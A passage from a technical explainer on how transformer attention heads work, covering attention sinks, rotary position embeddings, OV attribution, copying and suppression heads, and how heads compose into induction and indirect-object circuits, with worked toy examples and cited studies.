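Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe another way attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector. An early MLP layer then gives the token's vector a few enormous coordinates, known as massive activations. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, so $W_K$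 receives nearly the same input in every text and produces nearly the same key. A head becomes a sink head if its usual queries align better with that key than with the other keys.

Massive activations make attention sinks easier to form, but sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Replacing the normalisation with an element-wise function cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153, while the share of sink heads rose from 46% to 61%. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports suppressing massive activations without losing the sinks, by weakening the gradients that pass through the values.

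### Why models learn sinks

One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax head to have a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model attended substantially to ordinary tokens at the other positions, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to almost zero, and the model could then no longer output their average at the trigger. So any such model with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one allows a solution without a sink.

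The proof covers an artificial task, but training runs by Sun and colleagues suggest the same is true in language models. They added a gate to each head, computed from the current residual stream, as another way to switch the head off. The share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text just as well. With fixed gate settings, which can't respond to the text, the share was 41.3%. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment with a consistent result, in which the sink moved from the first token to an extra learned key that belongs to no token.

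Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose for sinks, which is to slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and in a deep model with a long context, repeated mixing could make the tokens' vectors too similar. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning marker. But removing the marker may disrupt much more than the amount of mixing. In their own training runs, a small model that had always seen the marker at the start lost its sinks without it, but its loss also jumped from 2.69 to 7.56.

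Their account also predicts stronger sinks with longer training contexts, but the evidence conflicts. In Barbero and colleagues' models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token contexts and common after training on much longer ones. In the larger models of Sun and colleagues, raising the maximum context length in training from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the share of sink heads only from 42% to 46%. When they trained only on predictions at positions from 2,048 to 4,096, the share fell to 1.2%. If sinks were mainly a defence against mixing in long contexts, they should have been most common in that model. Sun and colleagues think that sinks instead help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The two sets of models differ in size and training, so this doesn't settle the matter, but both sets of results are compatible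 with the idea that heads use sinks to do nothing when there is nothing to fetch.

Some sinks do carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In one kind, the sink's value vector has less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting it to zero hardly changes the model's final output. In the other, the value vector has a normal length, and the head broadcasts it to the whole image by writing nearly the same vector at every position. The two kinds look identical in the attention pattern, so a strong sink alone isn't proof that a head is idle. It is unclear whether language models have both kinds in similar proportions.

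### Rotary position embeddings

In most current language models, the score also depends directly on the distance between two tokens, through RoPE. It treats a query or key as $d_h/2$ pairs of coordinates, each of which spans a plane. At position $i$, it rotates the part of the vector in plane $m$ by the angle $i\theta_m$, with

$$\theta_m = b^{-2m/d_h}, \qquad m = 0, \dots, \tfrac{d_h}{2} - 1 .$$

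The base $b$ is typically 10,000. The first plane then turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product alone, so only the difference between the positions matters:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_\tau k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \tau = i - j,$$

where $R_\tau$ rotates each plane by $-\tau\theta_m$.

Suppose a single plane turns by 0.5 radians per token, and a feature pair's query and key parts point the same way in that plane. If they contribute 2 to the score at offset 0, they contribute $2\cos(0.5\tau)$ at offset $\tau$.

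| Offset (tokens back) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 2.00 | 1.76 | 0.14 | −1.98 | 1.92 |

The same two features attract attention at a distance of one token and repel it at six. If nothing else differs, the nearer token gets about 42 times the weight of the farther one. A pair weight is therefore a function of distance in these models,

$$P_{ab}(\tau) = \frac{(W_Q u_a)^\top R_\tau\, (W_K u_b)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

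and a list of pair weights computed from the matrices has to state the offset it applies to. RoPE also undoes one of the cancellations above. A learned key bias now contributes $q_i^\top R_\tau b_K$, which varies with distance and so does affect the pattern.

### What fast and slow rotation are for

RoPE does not necessarily make attention fade with distance, although its inventors argued that it does. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows this by constructing, for any query and any distance, a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. In the example above, turning the query part by 0.5 radians in the right direction moves the peak from offset 0 to offset 1.

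Gemma 7B has heads that attend almost only to the previous token, or only to the current one, and they rely mostly on the fastest-rotating planes. Fast planes help because moving one token changes the angle a lot. If a plane's contribution to the score peaks at 2 for offset 1, then offsets 0 and 2 get 1.08 when the plane turns by one radian per token, but 1.76 when it turns by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model also attends to previous tokens, but through parts of its matrices that span several heads. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with neither RoPE nor any other position information can't reliably attend this way, since repeated tokens would give it identical keys.

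Slow planes are better suited to matching content. A match worth 2 in a plane that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token is still worth 1.99 after 1,000 tokens. In Gemma 7B, the parts of the queries and keys in the slowest planes are on average much longer than the rest, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that these planes carry meaning. However, the lengths only set an upper limit on how much a plane can contribute. In the apostrophe head, fast planes pick out the previous token, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a slow band otherwise directs the head to the beginning marker.

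Over 128,000 tokens, even a plane turning by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token completes about two full turns, so a match can change sign. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the planes didn't rotate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and stayed almost the same on a second dataset. This suggests that the model doesn't need rotation in those planes. The gain is small, though, and the experiment used a context of 8,000 tokens, so it couldn't test the claim about very long texts.

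Later work ties the division between fast and slow planes more closely to the data. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes a trade-off. A faster plane distinguishes nearby positions more finely, but its contribution changes in one direction for only half a turn, about six tokens in the example, before the score starts to rise again. Useful frequencies are slow enough to cover the distances over which words in the training data depend on one another, and the fastest of these gives the sharpest contrast. *LeRoPE* (2026) lets the model learn the frequencies instead of using the fixed series and reports better language modelling.

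Distances longer than any in training cause a separate problem, because the slow planes reach unfamiliar angles. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) trained a 354-million-parameter model on contexts of 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity was 15.6 at that length and 293 at twice the length. YaRN, which slows the slow planes further and leaves the fast ones alone, reduced the 293 to 16.1 without retraining. So the unfamiliar angles caused most of the increase in perplexity, and the feature matches still worked once the angles were back in a familiar range. RoPE leaves $W_{OV}$ untouched, so what a head would write from a token doesn't depend on distance. García-Castellanos and colleagues propose rotating the values too, which would make it depend on distance.

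### Fewer interchangeable coordinates

The formula with $R_\tau$ shows why RoPE allows a change of coordinates $M$ only to rotate and rescale within each plane. After the change, the score is $q^\top M^\top R_\tau M^{-\top} k$, which equals the old one for all queries, keys and offsets only if

$$M^\top R_\tau = R_\tau M^\top \quad \text{for every } \tau .$$

Because the planes turn at different speeds, such an $M$ can't mix them. Within one plane, the only matrices that commute with rotations have the form

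$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -c \\ c & a \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation combined with a rescaling.

The earlier change of coordinates for the toy head, which turned the query $(2,1)$ into $(3,1)$ and Sally's key $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$, doesn't have this form. At offset 0, both versions give a score of 3. But at an offset where $R_\tau$ is a clockwise quarter turn, the original version gives $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$ and the changed one gives $3 \times 0 + 1 \times (-1) = -1$, so they are different heads.

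### Normalised queries and keys

Several recent models, including Olmo 3, normalise queries and keys after the projection by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Leaving out RoPE, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \cdot \frac{(\gamma_Q \odot W_Q x_i)\cdot(\gamma_K \odot W_K x_j)}{\rho(W_Q x_i)\;\rho(W_K x_j)},$$

where $\rho$ is a vector's root-mean-square size and $\gamma_Q$ and $\gamma_K$ hold learned constants. The numerator still expands into a sum over feature pairs. The denominator doesn't, because every feature at a position helps to determine the size of its query or key. The score is therefore no longer bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, and the matrices alone no longer fix a pair's contribution.

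In the toy head, the query is $(2,1)$ and Sally's key is $(1,1)$. If we scale both to length one for simplicity, the previous-Aunt match contributes 0.63 to her score and the name match 0.32, for a total of 0.95. Deleting "previous token was Aunt" leaves a score of 0.45, rather than the 0.32 we would get by subtracting the first term, because the deletion shortens the key to $(0,1)$ and normalisation compensates for the lost length. The name match therefore contributes 41% more, even though the name feature itself is unchanged.

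Holding the two sizes at their measured values on a given text restores an exact sum. QK attribution already treats the normalisation before $W_Q$ and $W_K$ this way, and the same drawback applies when a feature is deleted. The two sizes affect the pattern differently. The query's size is the same for all the tokens the head could read, but it divides the scores, so it doesn't cancel as an added term would. Halving it doubles every score, so the toy scores of 3, 1 and 0 would become 6, 2 and 0, and Sally's weight would rise from 0.84 to 0.98. The tokens' ranking stays the same. The key's size differs from token to token, so dividing by it can change which token scores highest.

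## What the value and output matrices write

In the toy example, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" with a weight of 0.84. The head's output is easier to split up than the attention score because, with the attention pattern fixed, the output is linear in the features at the attended token.

### OV attribution

The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ at position $i$. Replacing $x_j$ with a sum of features gives one term for each attended token and each feature active there. The dot product of a term with the direction $u_t$ of some target feature measures how strongly that term pushes the reading position towards the target:

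$$C_{ij}(b \to t) = A_{ij}\, f_{j,b}\, G_{tb}, \qquad G_{tb} = u_t^\top W_{OV}\, u_b .$$

So the contribution is the product of the attention weight, the source feature's activation and a fixed gain $G_{tb}$. This is OV attribution, which Luger and colleagues built into their tool alongside QK attribution. Bias, error and normalisation enter much as before.

Suppose the feature "current token is Sally" has activation 2 at the token "Sally" and a gain of 0.9 to the feature "say Sally", which raises the logit of "Sally". Suppose the corresponding features for "Tom" have the same activation and gain, and all other gains are zero.

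| Attended token | Attention weight | Activation × gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 0.844 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 1.52 to "say Sally" |
| Tom | 0.114 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.21 to "say Tom" |

The two names have equally strong messages, so the whole difference between 1.52 and 0.21 comes from the attention pattern.

For one target, the contributions of all tokens and features, plus the bias and error terms, add up exactly to the write's dot product with $u_t$. Contributions to different targets can overlap, so they don't divide up a fixed total. If "say a name" had a dot product of 0.5 with "say Sally", the same write would also contribute 0.76 to "say a name". An SAE computes its activations with separate reading directions and a threshold, so a contribution of 1.52 need not raise the target's measured activation by that amount.

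Some models add a learned bias $b_V$ to the values. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds $W_O b_V$ at every position, regardless of the attention pattern or the text.

### What a head can read and write

In the four-layer model, each head's $W_V$ reads from a 128-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its $W_O$ writes to another 128-dimensional subspace, which need not overlap with the first. Elhage and colleagues point out that because these subspaces are so small, two heads can easily write to completely separate parts of the residual stream.

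The low rank of $W_{OV}$ also limits copying. A matrix of rank 128 cannot raise the logits of 50,277 tokens independently, so a head that copies one token must also change the logits of others. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, copying heads raised the logits of similar tokens too, but by less.

Values have their own freedom of coordinates, separate from that of queries and keys. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $N$, the replacement

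$$W_V \to N W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}$$

leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged. Heads that share $W_V$ must also share $N$, but RoPE places no restriction on it. Choosing $N$ to be twice the identity doubles the length of every value vector and halves $W_O$, with no effect on the model. The length of a value vector therefore means little on its own.

### Copying

The simplest operation $W_{OV}$ can perform is turning "current token is X" into "say X". Luger and colleagues found this operation in a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that works on poetry. The head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In the QK attribution, a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV term goes from "current token is a line break" to "say a line break", as in an induction head that matches exact tokens, so rhyme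 affects only where the head attends.

The matrices have similarly distinct roles in the head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. This head also operates in sentiment classification and dialogue, with different query and key features in each, but in every example that Luger and colleagues examined, $W_{OV}$ copied whatever content the attended token held.

A head can copy only part of a token's information. Many tokenizers encode "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb endings.

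### Turning one feature into a related one

A successor head attends to "Monday" and raises "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for such heads with tokens from eight ordered sequences, including numbers, months, days and letters. For each head, they computed the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

whose columns are attended tokens and whose rows are the resulting logits. The output of the first MLP layer takes the place of the raw embedding because that layer has already processed the token by the time a later head reads it. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

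Gould and colleagues then examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. An SAE trained on the first MLP layer's outputs had features that tended to respond to numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23. When they passed one of these features alone through $W_{OV}$ and $W_U$, the result favoured numbers ending in the next digit.

These features are unlikely to be an artefact of the SAE. A linear classifier trained to read the last digit of numbers learned similar directions (average cosine 0.71). It also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences without further training. "February" and "2" therefore seem to share a feature for being second in a sequence.

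This suggests how one head can serve several sequences. If the vector for "February" is roughly a part for "second" plus a part for "month", then $W_{OV}$ transforms each part separately because it is linear. The output from the "second" part can raise the logits of everything in third place, and the output from the "month" part can raise the logits of months, so "March" gains from both. Gould and colleagues tested whether vectors split this way by combining the position part of one token with the sequence part of another. The combined vectors generally decoded to the right token, even for Roman numerals, which the team had left out when fitting the two parts. But the successor head didn't always map these vectors to the right successor, so the split misses something the head uses.

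### Suppression

A head can also lower the logit of the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* describes one such head, the eighth head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers start to predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

Both halves of this behaviour are visible in the weights. On the output side, the study computed the same kind of matrix as Gould and colleagues. Its diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, that entry is among the ten most negative in its column. On the attention side, the study used each token's unembedding vector as a query, to imitate a strong prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the matching key received the highest score. The output-side result also appears on real text. When the head attended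 strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

The researchers then deleted everything else the head does. They kept only the part of each attended token's write that lowers that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of attended tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the remaining writes with averages. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Restricting the writes alone preserved 81.1%, and restricting the attended tokens alone preserved 95.2%. This is unusually broad support for a description of one head, because the test used ordinary web text rather than a narrow task. The description doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

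### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would identify copying heads from their weights. Their starting point is the full map from attended tokens to logits, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A copying matrix should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones. A common summary is

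$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, in agreement with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the weights directly.

The calculation can use the 128 × 128 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ instead of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which has 50,277 rows, because the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Changing the coordinates of the values turns the smaller matrix into $N W_V W_E W_U W_O N^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues.

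Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sally" and "Tom", and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the summary score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to "Tom", the second column, lowers Tom's own logit by 1 and Sally's by 4. This happens because the eigenvectors, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, are only 18 degrees apart, and "Tom" alone is twice the second minus the first. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here 4. So if they are all positive, attending to a token raises its own logit on average, but attending to a particular token may lower it.

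A low score is also ambiguous. Suppose a head maps each day of the week to the next with equal strength. The eigenvalues of that 7 × 7 matrix are the seven complex seventh roots of 1, which sum to zero, so a perfect successor head for days would get the same score as a random matrix. Looking at the largest entries in each column avoids both problems but requires reading a much larger table.

### From the write to the prediction

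A head's write can affect the prediction directly, by staying in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. Let $w_t$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. With the final normalisation held fixed and its rescaling absorbed into $w_t$, the head's direct effect on that token's logit is

$$\Delta \ell_t = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, w_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

This is OV attribution with an unembedding row as the target. In the toy example, suppose each unit of "say Sally" or "say Tom" adds 1 to the matching logit and nothing to the other. The head then raises the "Sally" logit by 1.52 and the "Tom" logit by 0.21, which multiplies the odds of "Sally" over "Tom" by $e^{1.31} \approx 3.7$.

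Writes can also act through later layers, which read them as input. For the suppression head in GPT-2 Small, the direct path to the output accounts for most of the effect on the model's loss. This is plausible because only one attention layer follows that head, but other components often read what early heads write.

In the toy text, some earlier head must have written "previous token was Aunt" at "Sally". Multiplying that write by $W_U$ ranks tokens, as it would for any vector, but the ranking gives little indication of the write's purpose, because the toy head uses the feature in its keys. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that one would completely misunderstand the role of the heads that supply induction heads with the previous token without tracing where their output goes.

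Later layers can also remove information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some heads do this. These heads attend mainly to the current token, and their $W_{OV}$ has large negative eigenvalues, so they add roughly the negative of what they read.

Even late in the model, a head's direct effect can differ from the effect of removing it. *Copy Suppression* describes an example with sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which three GPT-2 Small heads copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, later heads partly compensated. The suppression head and a second one like it accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less of a prediction to suppress. Other heads began to copy the name. The direct effect of the three copying heads therefore overstates how much the prediction depends on them.

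### The dispute over attention as explanation

These formulas help clarify an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they mostly don't. They studied classifiers and question-answering models in which a recurrent network processed the text and a single attention layer then combined the resulting vectors. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing those weights should change the prediction.

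Neither expectation held consistently. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 1 means they rank the words in the same order. The weights also agreed poorly with the effect of leaving words out, although that effect and the gradients agreed noticeably better with each other. For one negative film review, Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

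A likely reason is that the recurrent network had already mixed information between words, so the vector at "was" could carry information about "waste". When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Transformers also mix information between positions, so their attention weights in later layers have the same problem.

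Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They trained models to find alternative attention patterns and tested these in a simple diagnostic model. The alternatives did poorly, which suggests that they lacked useful information held in the original weights. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) raises the related objection that changing attention weights without retraining the model can bias the evaluation. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model does. A pattern that highlights "waste" is plausible whether or not the prediction depends on it.

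*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to rank input words by importance when other methods exist for that purpose. This objection seems right for ranking words, but studying a head's mechanism requires both the attention weight and what the head writes, which the weight leaves out.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to consider the lengths of the vectors as well as the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues use a version of this idea in their diagrams, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector. An attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 scores 0.5, so it contributes far more despite its smaller weight.

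The length of $W_{OV} x_j$ is a safer measure than the length of $v_j$, which depends on the choice of $N$. But length doesn't account for direction. Two long writes can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long write may have little effect if later layers barely read from its direction.

### Splitting a change into values and pattern

When an intervention changes a head's output, it may have changed the values, the attention pattern or both. Write $a_j$ for the attention weights at one reading position, and mark the original run with 0 and the altered run with 1. Adding and subtracting $a^1_j v^0_j$ splits the change in output exactly:

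$$\Delta o = W_O \sum_j a^1_j\, \Delta v_j \;+\; W_O \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v^0_j .$$

The first sum is the change in the values, weighted by the new attention pattern, and the second is the change in the pattern, applied to the old values.

The identity is exact, but so is the alternative that pairs the old pattern with the change in values and the new values with the change in pattern. For example, if two edits to the toy head reduce Sally's weight from 0.84 to 0.42 and halve the activation of "current token is Sally", the contribution to "say Sally" falls by 1.14, from 1.52 to 0.38. The formula above assigns 0.38 of this fall to the values and 0.76 to the pattern, and the alternative swaps these amounts. The choice matters whenever the pattern and the values both change at the same token.

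Zou, Sun and colleagues used the first version in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) to study how models report changes to their own activations. They showed a model ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The text was the same with or without the added vector, so the model could not work out the answer from the text alone.

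With the digits 0 to 9 as labels, accuracy on altered runs was 48% for Qwen3-4B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B and 84% for Gemma 3 12B, while guessing among the positions would give 10%. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below 7% in all three models. Zou and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures don't describe concepts in general.

They then searched for a set of 32 middle-layer heads that influence whether the model reports any position. Copying these heads' outputs from an altered run into an unaltered one raised the rate of these reports from 11% to 42% in Qwen, from 37% to 69% in Llama and from 12% to 63% in Gemma, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. To see what the heads contributed, Zou and colleagues removed each part of the split from the heads' outputs in altered runs. The table gives the percentage of correct positions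 over 30,000 trials per model, using digit labels and a separate set of well-located concepts.

| Model | Nothing removed | Pattern change removed | Value change removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 38.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7 | 74.1 | 13.9 | 2.6 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the reports depend heavily on changed values passing through these heads. With both parts removed, Llama still names the right position in half of the trials, so it must rely largely on other routes.

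The small drops in the second column understate the role of attention because, as Zou and colleagues note, their value term includes the interaction between the changes in attention and values. In Qwen, the changed keys raised the score of the token after the altered word by 1.70 on average, which multiplies the token's weight by about 5.5 before the softmax normalizes the weights. The split counts the extra attention to that token's changed value as part of the value term.

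In Qwen, the value changes were only 16% larger overall for concepts the model located well than for concepts it located poorly, but the value term in the heads' output was 2.9 times as large. Zou and colleagues attribute most of this gap to attention weights that lined up better with the changed values.

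## How attention heads build on one another

In the toy text, an earlier head must have written "previous token was Aunt" at "Sally", because a token's embedding holds no information about its neighbours. This is an example of composition, in which one head writes information that a later head uses in its query, key or value.

### Queries, keys and values

Take head 1 in an earlier layer and head 2 in a later one. Head 1 adds $\sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_m$ to the residual stream at position $j$. If head 2 uses that write in its key, its score for positions $i$ and $j$ includes the term

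$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm}\; x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_m ,$$

where $x_m$ is a vector that head 1 read and $x_i$ is the vector at head 2's reading position. A third token, at position $m$, now affects how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The same substitution gives the other two kinds of composition.

| Kind | Where head 1 writes | What it changes in head 2 | Matrix product |
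|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the reading position | the query, and so the attention pattern | $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
| K-composition | a position head 2 may read from | the key, and so the attention pattern | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
| V-composition | a position head 2 reads from | the value, and so the write | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |

With the attention patterns fixed, V-composition of two heads produces a term of the same form as a single head's output, with the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads composed this way carry information from two tokens back. A model with four layers of six heads has 24 heads but 216 pairs of heads in different layers, each of which could form a virtual head. When Elhage and colleagues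 removed all V-composition from a two-layer model without MLPs, keeping the attention patterns fixed, the loss changed little. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

### The composition score

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the matrix product relative to the sizes of its factors. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

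where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if head 2's keys ignore every direction that head 1 can write. If the two matrices are oriented at random in a 768-dimensional residual stream, it is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes.

A high score shows that head 2 can read much of what head 1 can write, but the two heads may never be active in the same text. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether head 1's output increases or decreases attention. Some of the overlap may also have no effect, for instance if head 1 changes the query in a way that adds the same amount to every token's attention score.

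Two heads with a low score may still communicate. An MLP layer between them may convert what the first head writes into something the second one reads. The heads may also share a single important direction that barely affects the score. For example, if two GPT-2 Small heads each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one, with the others oriented at random, their score is about 0.039, only slightly above the 0.036 expected by chance.

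### Induction step by step

The best-known use of composition is induction, which takes two heads. In the toy text, a previous-token head first attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Its $W_{OV}$ turns "current token is Aunt" into "previous token was Aunt", which it adds at "Sally" with activation 2. At the second "Aunt", the query of a later head, the induction head, contains "current token is Aunt", which matches "previous token was Aunt" in the key at "Sally" and adds 2 to the attention score. Finally, the induction head's $W_{OV}$ turns "current token is Sally" into "say Sally".

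The second step is K-composition. The induction head's $W_{QK}$ pairs two different features, but the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ pairs "current token is Aunt" with itself. Together, the two heads therefore check whether the current token is the same as the token just before the attended position. The strength of the match also depends on the first head's attention. If the previous-token head put only half its attention on "Aunt", the match would contribute 1 instead of 2, and the induction head's weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.84 to 0.67.

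Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in their two-layer model. They used the eigenvalue test to check that the product matrix tends to match equal tokens and that the induction heads' $W_{OV}$ copies tokens. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless there, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. When the current token had not occurred before, these heads attended to the first token. A software bug affected the published diagram of this model's composition scores, but the test on random tokens doesn't depend on those scores.

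### Induction in a large language model

Kamath and colleagues traced both heads' roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The features differ somewhat from those in the toy version. At "Sally", a few heads turn an "Aunt" feature from the previous token into a "last token was Aunt" feature. These heads' attention scores come mainly from pairing a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", which is also active on words like "Mr." So the heads attend to the previous token at least partly because of its content. The researchers left position out of their analysis, and they note that if a text had several titled names, each name should attend to the nearest title.

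The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" do so partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To stop the model from predicting "Sally" in the experiment described earlier, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the roughly 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most to copying the name.

Kamath and colleagues suspect that so many heads had to be steered because later heads compensate, starting to attend to "Sally" when an earlier head stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. This is good evidence for compensation, but it comes from a single text and doesn't identify the heads responsible.

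An induction head can match tokens that aren't identical. In the rhyme example with "gleam" and "dream", only the query-key match is fuzzy, and the head copies literally. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match antonyms, words across languages, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Early-layer induction heads in this model often copy after literal matches, while fuzzier matching is more common in the middle layers. The usual score for finding induction heads counts only exact repeats, so it doesn't measure fuzzy matching.

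K-composition can also make an attention pattern hard to explain from the tokens alone. In the passage about a trip to Zambia, for instance, Luger and colleagues traced the "Zambian" feature at the token "a" to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example of a longer chain is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small in 2022. (A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together.) It completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main path runs through three of the classes:

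| Heads | What they do | How the next heads use it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | attend from the second "John" to the first and write that the name is repeated | V-composition |
| Inhibition heads | attend from the last word to the second "John" and pass on which name to avoid | Q-composition |
| Mover heads | attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy the name to the output | direct effect on the logits |

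Previous-token and induction heads detect the repetition in another way. The circuit also has negative movers, such as the suppression head in GPT-2 Small, and backup movers, which copy the name when the main movers are ablated.

Researchers already knew which heads communicate in this circuit, so they used it to test methods meant to find the signals between those heads.

### Signals in a few dimensions

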